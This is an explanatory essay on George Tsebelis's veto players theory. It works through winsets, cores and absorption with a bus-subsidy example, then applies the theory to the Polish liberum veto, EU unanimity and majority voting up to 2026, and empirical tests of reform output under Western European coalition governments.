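# Veto players and the status quo: what happens when more people must approve a change

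## What a veto player is and how required consent protects the status quo

Veto players theory is a political science account of why some governments change their policies readily and others hardly at all. It starts with the people and bodies that must agree to a change and what each of them wants. George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed it as a way to compare countries that older classifications separated: presidential and parliamentary regimes, one- and two-chamber legislatures, and two-party and multiparty systems. The United States and Italy have almost nothing in common under those classifications, but in both, a new law must satisfy several independent actors. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, therefore expects large policy changes to be difficult in both countries.

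The idea is much older than the name. Montesquieu and James Madison both defended two-chamber legislatures because each chamber could refuse what the other wanted. The idea also applies outside government. Any juror can block a verdict that must be unanimous, either of two nurses can block a hospital drug that both must sign for, and a person can block an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands) that must wait for their permission.

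A change is possible only if everyone who must consent to it prefers it to the status quo. Requiring one more party's consent can therefore make change harder but never easier.

### The basic terms

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change of the status quo, and the status quo is the policy or state of affairs in force before anyone makes a proposal. (What a refusal leaves in place is usually the status quo, though some rules put something else there, known as the reversion point.)

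An approval point, which political scientists also call a veto point, is a stage at which a refusal stops or delays an action. The number of approval points can differ from the number of veto players. Britain's House of Lords is an approval point because it can delay a bill, but Tsebelis does not count it as a veto player because the House of Commons can eventually overrule it. A single party that controls two chambers holds two approval points but is only one veto player, so a bill it supports passes both chambers.

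All versions of the theory assume that veto holders will block policies that go against their interests (Ganghof 2003). Tsebelis excludes deals in which a player accepts a bad proposal in return for a favour on another issue, because with enough favours almost any outcome becomes acceptable to almost anyone, and the theory could no longer rule anything out. This exclusion limits the theory, since a veto may make a change harder without preventing it where players can trade favours for consent.

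### A worked example on one scale

Suppose a city can pay any percentage of each bus fare and now pays 40. Two people must agree to any change. One wants the city to pay 50 percent and the other wants 70, and each prefers whichever of two figures is closer to their ideal.

The player at 50 is 10 points from the status quo and prefers any figure closer than that, so this player accepts everything between 40 and 60. The player at 70 is 30 points away and accepts everything between 40 and 100. Only the figures between 40 and 60 are acceptable to both. Those figures are the winset, the set of alternatives that all the veto players prefer to the status quo.

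Only the player at 50, who is nearer to the status quo, determines the upper limit. On any single scale, if all the players want to move in the same direction, the winset stretches from the status quo to a point twice as far away as the nearest player's ideal. If any two want to move in opposite directions, the winset is empty.

Now add a third person whose consent is also necessary. The effect depends on where that person stands.

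| Third player's ideal | Figures the third player accepts | Winset | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third player | | 40 to 60 | 50 to 70 |
| 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 60 | 50 to 70 |
| 45 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 | 45 to 70 |
| 30 | 20 to 40 | empty | 30 to 70 |

A player at 60 has a full veto but never needs to use it, because any proposal that both the player at 50 and the player at 70 accept also suits someone between them. This is called absorption. The added veto player changes nothing because its preferences lie among those of the existing players. Adding a player at 45, who also wants the subsidy to rise but by less, halves the range of proposals that every player would accept. Adding a player at 30, who wants the subsidy to fall, leaves no proposal that can pass.

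The last column of the table gives the core, the set of positions that cannot be changed because any move away from them makes some veto player worse off. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this the Pareto set when every player must agree. Unlike the winset, the core does not depend on where the status quo is. With players at 50 and 70, the core runs from 50 to 70. If the city paid 55, the player at 70 would oppose any cut and the player at 50 would oppose any rise. At 45 both would welcome a rise, so 45 is outside the core. Adding a player at 30 widens the core from 20 points to 40, so that it runs from 30 to 70. It now includes the present figure of 40, which the original two players could have raised.

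The core also explains why an added player may have no effect for years and then block a change. Suppose the third player's ideal is 90. With the status quo at 40, this player accepts any increase the other two would accept, so the winset stays at 40 to 60. But the core now runs from 50 to 90. If the city were paying 80 instead, the players at 50 and 70 would both accept a cut to between 60 and 80, and the player at 90 would refuse. Only a player whose ideal lies inside the existing core is sure to make no difference at any status quo.

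Tsebelis calls the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo "policy stability" and measures it by the size of the winset. Tsebelis chose this measure partly because a larger winset contains more proposals that could win, so it is more likely that one of them also meets outside constraints, such as a budget. A small winset allows only small changes, and if any change takes time or effort, the players may not bother with a small one. Which proposal passes depends on the agenda setter, who chooses the proposal that the others must accept or refuse.

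### A bias in the rules and a bias in the mind

With players at 30, 50 and 70, the subsidy stays at 40 even though none of them thinks 40 is the right figure. It stays there only because a change needs the consent of all three, not because any of them is cautious, lazy or fond of the old arrangement.

Psychologists and economists use "status quo bias" to mean an individual's tendency to stay with the current option, even when nobody else has to consent to a change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose among four investments, none of which was presented as the current one. Others were told that the money was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Of the students with the neutral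 version, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. When the inheritance was already in municipal bonds, 47 percent left it there; when it was in something else, only 21 percent moved it into them. The groups behind these percentages were small, between 19 and 92 students, but the same ordering appeared for 17 of the 24 options that the questionnaire offered in sets of four. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the average effect with an election in which two candidates would split the vote evenly if neither held the office. If one of them did, that candidate would win 59 to 41.

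People making real choices showed the same pattern as the students, who had no money at stake and may have been careless. Among Harvard employees who first enrolled for health insurance in 1986, 9.8 percent chose the university's long-standing Blue Cross plan, compared with 31 percent of those already enrolled. The following year, fewer than 4 percent of all enrollees changed plans. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer three kinds of possible explanation. Considering a change and making it can take time, effort or money, so staying put can be rational. People also weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and they feel committed to their earlier choices.

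The two biases call for different remedies, and neither remedy would work on the other bias. Relabelling the options so that none appears as the current one should weaken the psychological bias seen in the Harvard employees. Dropping the requirement that the player at 30 agree would allow the bus subsidy to change at once.

They can also add up. Suppose the players at 50 and 70 are each slightly attached to the present figure and will accept a new one only if it is at least 5 points closer to their ideal. The player at 50 now accepts only 45 to 55, the player at 70 accepts 45 to 95, and the winset shrinks by half, from 20 points to 10.

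### Two issues at once

Most real proposals involve more than one question. Suppose the city also decides what percentage of school meals it pays for, and that this figure is also 40 now. Each position is then a point on a graph with fares on one axis and meals on the other, and the status quo is (40, 40). The player who wanted 50 on fares wants 60 on meals, so their position is (50, 60). The player who wanted 70 on fares is content with 40 on meals, so their position is (70, 40).

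Each player's circle is centered on their ideal and passes through the status quo. The player accepts any point inside it, because that point is nearer to the ideal than the status quo is. The winset is the lens where the two circles overlap, with tips at (40, 40) and (70, 70). The core is the straight line that joins the two ideals.

A third player at (60, 50) stands exactly halfway along that line. The circle around this player passes through both tips of the lens and encloses all of it, so the extra veto has no effect. Tsebelis proves that the same is true of any player on the straight line between the original two. The perpendicular bisector of the line from the status quo to a proposal separates the points nearer to the proposal from those nearer to the status quo. If both original players prefer the proposal, they are both on its side of the bisector. The whole line between them is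 then on that side too, so the third player also prefers the proposal. With three or more original players, the line between them becomes a triangle or a larger polygon, and with three or more issues the bisector becomes a plane, but the reasoning is the same.

A player counts as "between" the original two here only if it is on the line that joins them. A player at (52, 42) is between them on both fares and meals, but it is some way off that line and would refuse (70, 68), which they both accept. A player can therefore be moderate on each issue separately and still not be absorbed.

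The proof also depends on the circles. Tsebelis treats them as a simplification that doesn't affect the logic, which is right for the general claim about adding players. But absorption can fail without them, because a player in the middle with unusual priorities can still block a change. If the player at (60, 50) cared about school meals but not fares, this player would accept only figures for meals between 40 and 60, and so would veto (68, 68), which the other two would accept.

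With a third player at (30, 30), the three ideals form a triangle around the status quo at (40, 40). Any proposal would move policy away from at least one player's ideal, so the winset is empty, as it was on the single scale with a player at 30.

### How number and distance matter

The 1995 article condenses all this into three propositions, each with a condition that summaries tend to drop.

The winset does not grow when more players must agree, because whatever satisfies four players also satisfies any three of them. The larger group's winset is therefore always contained in the smaller group's. It can stay the same size, as it does in cases of absorption, where an added player has no effect. In a footnote, *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* (Tsebelis, 2005), a later paper on the European Union's treaty negotiations, similarly qualifies the claim that more veto players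 make change harder: some additions have no effect, but none makes change easier.

The comparison holds only when the original players and the status quo stay the same, so three veto players are not always more obstructive than two. Three players at 70, 80 and 90 can raise the bus subsidy from 40 to as much as 100, while the pair at 50 and 70 can raise it only to 60. For this reason, Tsebelis warns in the 2002 book that simply counting veto players may mislead. He argues that having many veto players who are far apart is enough to produce stability, whereas having few makes change possible but does not ensure it. For example, a single decision-maker who prefers the status quo will keep it.

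If one player stays put and another moves directly away along the same line, the winset does not grow. For example, if one player stays at 70 and the other moves from 50 to 45, the winset shrinks from 40–60 to 40–50. If that player moves on to 30, the winset vanishes. When both players move, the winset can grow even as they get farther apart. Players at 60 and 90 are farther apart than players at 50 and 70, but their winset is larger, running from 40 to 80. The rule for a single moving player follows from absorption. Players at 45 and 70 absorb anyone at 50, so the two of them can agree on no more than all three could, and all three can agree on no more than the pair at 50 and 70.

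### Bodies that vote by majority

Many veto players are assemblies, committees or parties whose members disagree among themselves. If such a body decides by majority, no single member's consent is needed, and the body counts as one collective veto player.

This works on a single scale. Suppose a committee of five, with ideals at 20, 45, 50, 80 and 95, votes on changing the bus subsidy from its current level of 40. Any figure between 40 and 60 wins the votes of the members at 50, 80 and 95. Above 60, the member at 50 votes against the change and it loses its majority. No figure below 40 gets three votes. The committee therefore accepts exactly what a single person at 50 would accept.

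With two issues there is usually no such middle member. Tsebelis describes a legislature of three parties, any two of which can pass a budget for defence and social security. Unless the three ideals lie on one straight line, some pair can always agree to replace the status quo, wherever it is. If the players at (50, 60), (70, 40) and (30, 30) each hold a veto, they cannot change a status quo of (40, 40), but if the same three decide by majority, the players at (50, 60) and (70, 40) can pass any policy in their lens.

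Tsebelis treats a majority body as though it were one person by using the yolk, an idea from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. A line through the map is a median line if a majority of the members lie on it or to one side of it, and a majority lie on it or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and it roughly marks the middle of the body. If the yolk has radius r and its centre is at distance d from the status quo, everything the body could vote for lies within a distance d + 2r of that centre. For a single person, r is zero and the formula gives the ordinary circle through the status quo. In large assemblies r is usually very small, so a chamber with hundreds of members behaves much like one person at the centre of its yolk.

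The remaining proposition, on internal cohesion, comes from this formula. As the yolks of the collective players grow, so does the area that contains the winset, and policy stability falls. A divided body has more possible majorities, so small changes may pass even where three individuals in the same positions would be deadlocked. But the proposition concerns how far the winset could reach, and the winset may fill only part of that area. It also assumes simple majorities. Where a body needs a supermajority (a share of votes above one half), Tsebelis finds that greater cohesion makes change easier.

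### Counting the veto players in a government

Some veto players, such as a president or a legislative chamber, get their veto from a constitution. Tsebelis calls these institutional veto players. Others are partisan veto players, the parties in a governing coalition, which gain a veto when they join and lose it when they leave.

Partisan veto players have a less secure veto than institutional ones. A coalition partner's agreement is not strictly necessary when the other governing parties have enough votes to pass a bill without it, and it is not sufficient either, since the partner's own members may rebel. Tsebelis still counts each partner as a veto player because a party whose partners ignore it on a serious issue can resign and force them to negotiate a new government.

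A stable coalition can turn one collective player into several. Tsebelis imagines a parliament in which five parties each hold a fifth of the seats. If any three can form a majority, there are ten possible majorities and no party is indispensable. If three parties commit to governing together, each becomes a veto player, and the winset shrinks to what all three accept. In the bus example, the committee of five could raise the subsidy if its members voted freely. But if the members at 20, 45 and 50 formed a fixed coalition, the member at 20 would block every increase and the other two would block every cut.

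Counting the veto players in a real country therefore means listing the institutions whose consent the constitution demands, replacing any that a stable coalition controls with the parties in that coalition, and then removing every player that the others absorb. In 1995 Tsebelis applied absorption only to bodies with the same political make-up, such as two chambers with identical majorities. The general rule came with the proof of 2000. In Germany, where much legislation also needs the upper house's consent, there are two veto players when a two-party government controls both houses. If the opposition controls the upper house, there are three, and the third's position is likely to be far from those of the other two.

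Besides presidents, chambers and parties, veto players may include courts that can strike down laws, armies, or the unions and employers who must agree to a national wage settlement. The number of veto players in a country can differ from one issue to the next. Tsebelis leaves these extra players out of broad comparisons, assuming that such variations cancel out, but holds that anyone who studies a single case has to find them all.

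### Whether stability is a good thing

In this theory, "policy stability" and "deadlock" are approving and critical names for the same condition. Tsebelis does not recommend either many veto players or few, because people who dislike the status quo will want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it will want one that cannot. Tsebelis concedes that this point looks trivial but adds, "I have been surprised by how often people ignore this tautology."

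The examples in the 1995 article show that the value of quick decisions depends on whether one wants to change the status quo. Opponents of the French *ancien régime* or of white minority rule in South Africa needed a system that could decide quickly. Where civil rights are already established, their defenders have reason to prefer a system that cannot easily act. According to Tsebelis, many veto players tend to keep deficits at the level a country is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

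Scholars are similarly divided. Many political scientists value a government's ability to respond when conditions change. Many economists worry more about governments that cannot bind themselves, since investors hold back if the rules may change. The 2002 book cites research by Witold Henisz in which growth and investment were higher where the political system could not change the economic rules. But deadlock also has drawbacks that a count of blocked laws would miss. When legislation is stuck, Tsebelis expects parliamentary governments to fall, presidential regimes to become more vulnerable to military takeover, and judges and officials to make more of the decisions themselves, knowing that the legislature will struggle to overrule them.

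Vetoes also protect people who would lose a plain majority vote. Chen and Ordeshook (1998) describe federalism and two-chamber legislatures as devices that shield minorities by raising the number of votes needed to change the status quo. Such devices generally stop short of unanimity, the limiting case in which every individual or identifiable group has a veto.

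## Unanimity in practice: the Polish parliament and the European Union

The parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state in eastern Europe that lasted until 1795, allowed a single member to stop its work, and it ended up passing almost no laws. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers adopt EU laws, worked largely by unanimity from 1966 until the 1980s, and every government still has a veto there on taxation and most foreign policy. The EU has kept acting under unanimity, but sometimes only after paying a reluctant government for its consent.

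### The liberum veto

Any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session by calling out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow it!"). This right, the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto"), rested on the belief that all nobles were equal. Each deputy answered to a regional assembly of nobles, and outvoting even one region seemed to violate that equality.

At first, a veto struck down only the law in question, and other deputies often persuaded or frightened the dissenter into backing down. From the middle of the seventeenth century, the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as a single whole, so a deputy who objected to one tax cancelled every other law of the session too.

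Many accounts date the first use of the liberum veto to 1652, when a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending the Sejm beyond its legal time limit. There is no evidence for some historians' suspicion that a powerful magnate was behind the objection. It set a precedent, though it did not end the session before its time limit. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, ended a Sejm before it had finished its business. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had elected a presiding officer.

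About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those 53 failures to the liberum veto. Sessions failed more often towards the end of this period. Under Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733 with an interruption, 8 of 18 sessions passed laws. In the following thirty years, only one session did.

A chamber this large would have struggled to reach unanimity even if every deputy had been honest. Suppose that each of 150 deputies independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. Almost four in five proposals would fail, even though the average proposal would have the support of 99 percent of the chamber.

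Russia and Prussia, which wanted their neighbour to stay weak, made the problem worse by bribing deputies to use their vetoes. The liberum veto let them defeat a proposal by bribing only the deputy who would take the least money, whereas under majority rule they would have had to win over about half the chamber. In Tsebelis's terms, the two states had become veto players in the Commonwealth, with preferences far from those of most deputies.

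The nobles could get around the veto by declaring a session a "confederated" Sejm, which decided by majority. Reforms in the 1760s also introduced majority voting for most economic and tax matters, but conservatives with foreign backing wrote the liberum veto into a set of fundamental laws in 1768. A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Four years later, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up what remained of the country.

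### How much of the collapse the veto explains

Many historians consider the liberum veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, since it stopped the state from reforming itself while its neighbours grew stronger. Those neighbours paid for vetoes and defended the rule in 1768, which supports this view, since they would probably not have done so if they had thought the veto made no difference.

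Other evidence suggests that the veto does not fully explain the Sejm's failures or the partitions. Twenty-one of the 53 failed sessions broke down for other reasons. The veto was also no longer in force when the final partitions came. In 1793 a confederated Sejm, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, approved the second partition and undid the new constitution. Majority rule did not protect the country against foreign armies, but it may have come too late, after decades in which the Sejm could not raise the money or troops to resist them.

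The veto also had benefits. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits it with restraining the king and helping to make religious tolerance and limited government normal in Poland while religious wars devastated much of Europe. Michael Munger, who reviewed Tsebelis's 2002 book for the Independent Institute, accepts that most people blame the veto for the Commonwealth's fall. He doesn't dispute that it made the government weak, but he doubts that a weak government is the worst way for a country to fail.

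### Why a single holdout can charge a price

Tsebelis leaves favours out of the theory, but the Polish deputies sold their vetoes. Munger argues that a veto is a kind of property right. Its owner can use it or trade it for something else, just as a landowner can refuse to sell or wait for a better offer.

Suppose ten towns plan a shared water plant that would be worth 10 to each of them. If all ten must agree, one town can refuse to sign unless the others pay it 50. The other nine stand to gain 90 between them, so they are better off paying than losing the plant. If only eight towns had to agree, the others could ignore the demand and go ahead. The town can demand this payment only because the plant can't go ahead without its signature, and it may want the plant as much as the others do.

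If several towns do this, they may fail to build a plant that all of them want. For example, if each of the ten insists on a fifth of the total benefit, their demands add up to twice what the plant is worth.

A town that asks for money may also have a real complaint. If the plant would pollute its river, a payment is fair compensation that the town might never have received under majority rule. The other towns often can't tell whether a town is bluffing, because a bluffing town has every reason to claim the same losses as one with a real complaint.

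### Buchanan and Tullock's two cost curves

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this problem to work out how many people should have to agree to a collective decision. They imagined a person choosing the rule without knowing which side of future disputes they would be on. This person considers both the harm they can expect from decisions others make against their will and the time and effort of reaching a decision. The expected harm falls as the required share of consent rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, since they can then refuse anything harmful. The time and effort increase with the number of people who must agree, most steeply near unanimity, where each person's consent becomes indispensable and holding out becomes profitable.

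If *k* is the number of people who must agree, *E(k)* the expected harm and *D(k)* the cost of deciding, the best rule is the *k* that minimizes *E(k) + D(k)*. The invented figures below show how this works for the ten towns.

| Towns that must agree | Expected harm | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if the harm is five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 210 |
| 7 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 164 |
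| 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 9 | 10 | 35 | 45 | 85 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Eight is the best number here, because requiring a ninth town to agree would save 10 in harm but add 15 in bargaining. If the decisions could do five times as much harm, unanimity would be best despite the extra bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different rules for different subjects, and that simple majority has no special status among them. The EU, for example, lets a large majority set product standards but requires every government to agree to a tax.

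The argument's weak point is that it counts the harm under unanimity as zero. People can veto any decision that would hurt them, but they can still suffer because a decision was never made. The right of any deputy to refuse to pay for soldiers did not make a Polish noble safer when his estate lay in the path of a foreign army. Such losses could be counted as part of the cost of deciding, but that cost then depends on how bad the status quo is, and unanimity becomes a poor rule wherever doing nothing is dangerous.

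### From the Luxembourg compromise to the single market

The six founding members of what became the EU had agreed by treaty that from January 1966 they would take many decisions by qualified majority, a supermajority in which larger countries had more votes. France objected and stayed away from Council meetings for the second half of 1965. In the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, the six agreed to keep looking for a solution acceptable to all whenever one said that very important interests were at stake. France added that discussion must then continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the treaty did not change, but in practice unanimity became the norm.

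In 1986 the members, by then twelve, signed a treaty called the Single European Act, which took effect in July 1987. It extended qualified majority voting to most of the laws needed for a single market, in which goods, services, money and workers could cross borders freely. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. He argues that this happened because the governments had stopped being separate veto players and become one collective player.

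In a simplified example, twelve governments are placed on a single scale from the one that wants the least regulation to the one that wants the most. Under unanimity, the core stretches from the first government to the twelfth, and no policy within it can change. If the governments have equal votes and any nine can pass a law, the core runs only from the fourth to the ninth, and the three governments at each end can no longer block a change alone.

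The timing fits this account, but other changes came at about the same time. In 1985 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a programme of about 300 measures with a deadline of 1992, so some of the surge in laws came from an increase in proposals. The European Court of Justice had also ruled in 1979 that a product lawfully sold in one member state could generally be sold in the others. A government could no longer be sure of keeping foreign goods out by blocking a common standard, so it had less to gain from a veto.

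The governments' wishes had changed too. All twelve had to ratify the Single European Act, so each chose to give up vetoes it could have kept. They presumably expected to like most of the laws that would follow, and might have passed many of them even if unanimity had still been required.

Taxation offers a rough test because the Act kept the unanimity rule for the tax measures in the Commission's programme. These moved more slowly than most of the other measures, as Tsebelis's account predicts. But governments also disagree more about taxes than about toy safety, and in 1992 they agreed unanimously on a minimum rate of value-added tax. The change in the voting rule probably sped up the single market, but the evidence does not show that it would have been enough without the new programme and the governments' desire to carry it out.

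### How much a qualified majority still blocks

A qualified majority can be hard to reach. In a 2005 paper on the EU's treaty negotiations, Tsebelis counts how many of the possible combinations of member states could pass a law. About 8 percent could with 15 members, but only 3.6 percent could with 25 members and the voting weights of the Treaty of Nice. Under unanimity, only one of the more than 33 million combinations of 25 members could pass a law.

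This method treats every combination as equally likely, although some alliances are more likely than others. Tsebelis had earlier criticised it for ignoring what governments want, but used it here because nobody yet knew how the new members would vote. The figures measure how strict a rule is, not how often laws will fail.

In 2003 a convention on a new EU constitution proposed that a law should need the support of half the member states, representing 60 percent of the population. This would have made laws easier to pass, raising the share of winning combinations of states to 22.5 percent. Spain and Poland refused because any rule based on population would have reduced their influence. Each had about 40 million people and 27 votes under the Nice rules, while Germany had 80 million people and 29 votes. The Nice rules stayed in force until Spain and Poland agreed.

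The final text raised the thresholds to 55 percent of states and 65 percent of the population. This made laws easier to block than the convention had intended and reduced the share of winning combinations to 10 percent. Tsebelis calls this an even split between the two sides, though 10 is somewhat nearer to 3.6 than to 22.5. The constitution failed after French and Dutch voters rejected it, but a later treaty adopted the same two percentages, and the Council still uses them.

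### Vetoes and concessions since 2025

Sanctions against Russia need the consent of all 27 governments, and the main economic ones expire unless renewed every six months. One government's refusal to renew would therefore end the existing policy instead of preserving it, which makes the threat of a veto more powerful. Hungary held up a renewal in January 2025 and agreed to it after the Commission made a statement about protecting energy supplies.

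In the summer of 2025, Slovakia delayed a new package of sanctions for several weeks to bargain over a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas. Slovakia depended heavily on that gas, so its complaint was real, but it could not veto the plan, which needed only a qualified majority. It used its veto over the sanctions instead. Slovakia relented in July after the Commission gave written assurances about supplies and prices, though it did not get the long exemption it had asked for.

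*Europe beyond unanimity on security*, an April 2026 commentary from PubAffairs Bruxelles, described the methods of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, as "extractive veto strategies". It urged the EU to extend majority voting before another government copied them.

Governments can sometimes bypass a veto, as the Polish nobles did with their confederated sessions. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion through "enhanced cooperation", a procedure in which at least nine states act together and the rest stay out. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia let the others go ahead on condition that they bear none of the cost themselves. A senior EU official has since suggested using the procedure again where unanimity fails, according to Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European Treaties*. The procedure works for a loan that some countries can guarantee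 without the others, but it would work less well for sanctions, since a banned product could still enter through any country that stayed out.

Even so, the vetoes have not halted EU foreign policy. EUalive's *22nd package against Russia* (2026) reports that the Commission presented its twenty-second package of sanctions on 23 November 2026. The number of packages does not show which measures the Commission left out because it expected a refusal.

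### Proposals to give up the remaining vetoes

In September 2026 eleven governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to look for ways to limit vetoes. They said they still wanted consensus where possible, but that without common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength", as Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports. They proposed that governments stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes. They also wanted more use of "constructive abstention", in which a government lets a decision it dislikes pass without having to apply it.

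Eleven governments are fewer than the fifteen needed for a qualified majority, let alone unanimity. Smaller countries see the veto as a possible lifeline, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026). Buchanan and Tullock's harm curve describes their concern. A small country may have only its veto to block a decision it fears, while a large one can usually find allies. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) makes the related argument that abstaining is no substitute for a sovereign government's right to refuse.

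The EU's treaties already allow governments to switch some subjects to majority voting through "passerelle" (footbridge) clauses. But using one requires unanimity, as the Robert Schuman Foundation points out, so any government can keep its veto by refusing to agree. Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai (2026), in *Future of the European Union*, found no consensus among the member states for majority voting and thought a change to the treaties unlikely.

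The European Commission (2026) argues that unanimity will be harder to reach if the Union admits new members. If every government had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, 27 governments would block about 24 percent of proposals, and 31 would block about 27 percent. The real effect could be smaller if the new members' preferences fall within the range of the existing members' preferences, or much larger if they fall outside it.

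Countries that want to join the EU face vetoes at many stages. The treaties require unanimity for the final decision but not for earlier steps, as Nikolaos Tzifakis explains in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* (2026). Governments added the earlier vetoes in the rules for each negotiation. They have since used them even at minor technical stages, which goes beyond what the rules originally provided for, according to Institut für Europäische Politik's *A Europe that acts* (2026). Each extra stage gives governments another chance to demand a concession, and a new government may take office before the next one. The extra stages would only cause delay if every government wanted the candidate to join and never changed its mind.

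On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed majority voting for intermediate steps in membership talks, such as opening a new group of negotiating topics. It also wants governments to use the passerelle clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). Future members could temporarily lose their votes in the Council if they seriously violated EU values.

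The final decision to admit a country would still need unanimity, and the plan includes an "emergency brake" for essential national interests, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026). The brake resembles the Luxembourg compromise, which also began as an exception for very important interests. The reform's effect would depend on how easily a government could use the brake and who would judge whether its reasons were sufficient.

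DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026) reports that the leaders of the 27 states discussed the proposals in mid-October and asked their governments to review them. The leaders did not adopt any of the proposals.

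## Coalition governments in Western Europe: testing the theory

A party in a coalition can block a law only because its partners need its votes or fear what will happen if it walks out, whereas the EU treaties guarantee each government in the Council its veto. Western Europe has had many coalitions, some between parties with similar positions and some between parties that agreed on little, so it is a good place to test whether vetoes prevent change as Tsebelis predicts.

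Researchers have found clear evidence of the predicted effect only in governments that would lose their majority if any one party left. In other governments, the parties in the cabinet are a poor guide to who can stop a law.

### Why distance should matter

Suppose two parties govern together and their ideal policies lie at 40 and 60 on a left–right scale from 0 to 100. Their core runs from 40 to 60, so if existing laws are spread evenly along the scale, the coalition cannot change a fifth of them. Partners at 20 and 80 cannot change three fifths, which leaves them half as many laws they could change. Adding a third partner at 50 makes no difference to either coalition, because that party would accept any change the other two both prefer. On a single scale, the number of laws a coalition passes should therefore depend on the distance between its two outermost parties, not on how many parties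 it has.

The theory predicts that divided coalitions will, on average, change fewer of the laws they might want to change, but it can't predict which ones. That would require knowing where the status quo lies on such a scale. Researchers can rarely tell because, as Tsebelis notes, a single bill on workers' health and safety may alter rules on compensation, pregnancy leave and mental health care that came from different laws and different governments.

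Tsebelis also expected governments to pass more laws the longer they lasted and the more they differed from their predecessors. A government that takes over from one with similar views inherits laws it mostly likes.

### Seventy-five labour laws

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested these predictions on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen countries from 1981 to 1991. Even a deadlocked coalition can pass technical amendments, so he had to identify which laws were significant. He found 75, an average of five per country, using the International Labour Organization's database of national labour laws and an international encyclopedia for labour lawyers.

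Tsebelis measured distance mainly using experts' judgements of where each party stood on a general left–right scale. He took the gap between the two veto players furthest apart, including any president or upper house that had a veto and a different political make-up.

Governments with a wider gap passed fewer significant laws, even after Tsebelis allowed for how long they lasted and how far they stood from the previous government. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, estimates that the most divided government passed on average about one fewer of these laws than a single-party government. That is a fair amount when a typical country passed five in a decade, but the evidence is thin. Four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, account for much of the result, and without them it is no longer statistically significant. Three of the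 four had been in office for a very long time.

Tsebelis then tested different types of government separately. In every type, more distance between the parties went with fewer laws. But the relationship was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance alone) only in minimal winning cabinets, where every party is needed for a majority.

### Which parties a government needs

In a hypothetical 100-seat parliament, party A has 40 seats, party B has 15, party C has 8 and other parties hold the remaining 37. A law needs 51 votes.

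| Governing parties | Seats | Type of cabinet | Votes needed to pass a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | Minimal winning | Both parties' |
| A, B and C | 63 | Oversized | A's and B's, but not C's |
| A alone | 40 | Minority | A's and at least 11 from other parties |

In the minimal winning cabinet, a law needs the consent of every party in government and no others. In the oversized cabinet, A and B could pass a law over C's objection. In the minority cabinet, A cannot pass a law without help from parties outside the cabinet.

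Suppose Tsebelis's theory about vetoes is right but cabinet membership is a poor measure of who has one. Then distance between governing parties should slow reform in minimal winning coalitions and have a weaker effect, or none, in minority and oversized governments. His own results fit this pattern, but he had too few minority and oversized governments to be sure.

### A larger test with 5,600 reforms

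Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used far more data in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They went through over 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a firm that researches politics and economics for businesses, and checked them against more than 200 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. From these they recorded about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy that 13 countries introduced between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

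The researchers counted only concrete changes. A report that a government "has started to fight rising levels of unemployment" would not count, but a new five-day qualification period for unemployment benefit would. They also counted each part of a package separately. For example, they counted two measures from a single sentence about a German labour law: a subsidy for placing unemployed people aged 55 and over in jobs, and looser employment protection for the same group.

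The analysis covered 291 country-years (one country in one year). The average country-year had just under 18 measures, and the range was 1 to 52. Angelova and colleagues took the parties' positions from their election manifestos, so a party's position could change between elections, whereas Tsebelis's expert scores stayed fixed. They also compared each country with itself in other years, which kept permanent differences between countries, such as their electoral systems, from distorting the results.

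Across all governments, the distance between the governing parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. In minimal winning cabinets, however, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the distance was zero, as in a single-party government, to about 14 when it was at its widest. In minority and oversized cabinets, the estimated effect was slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

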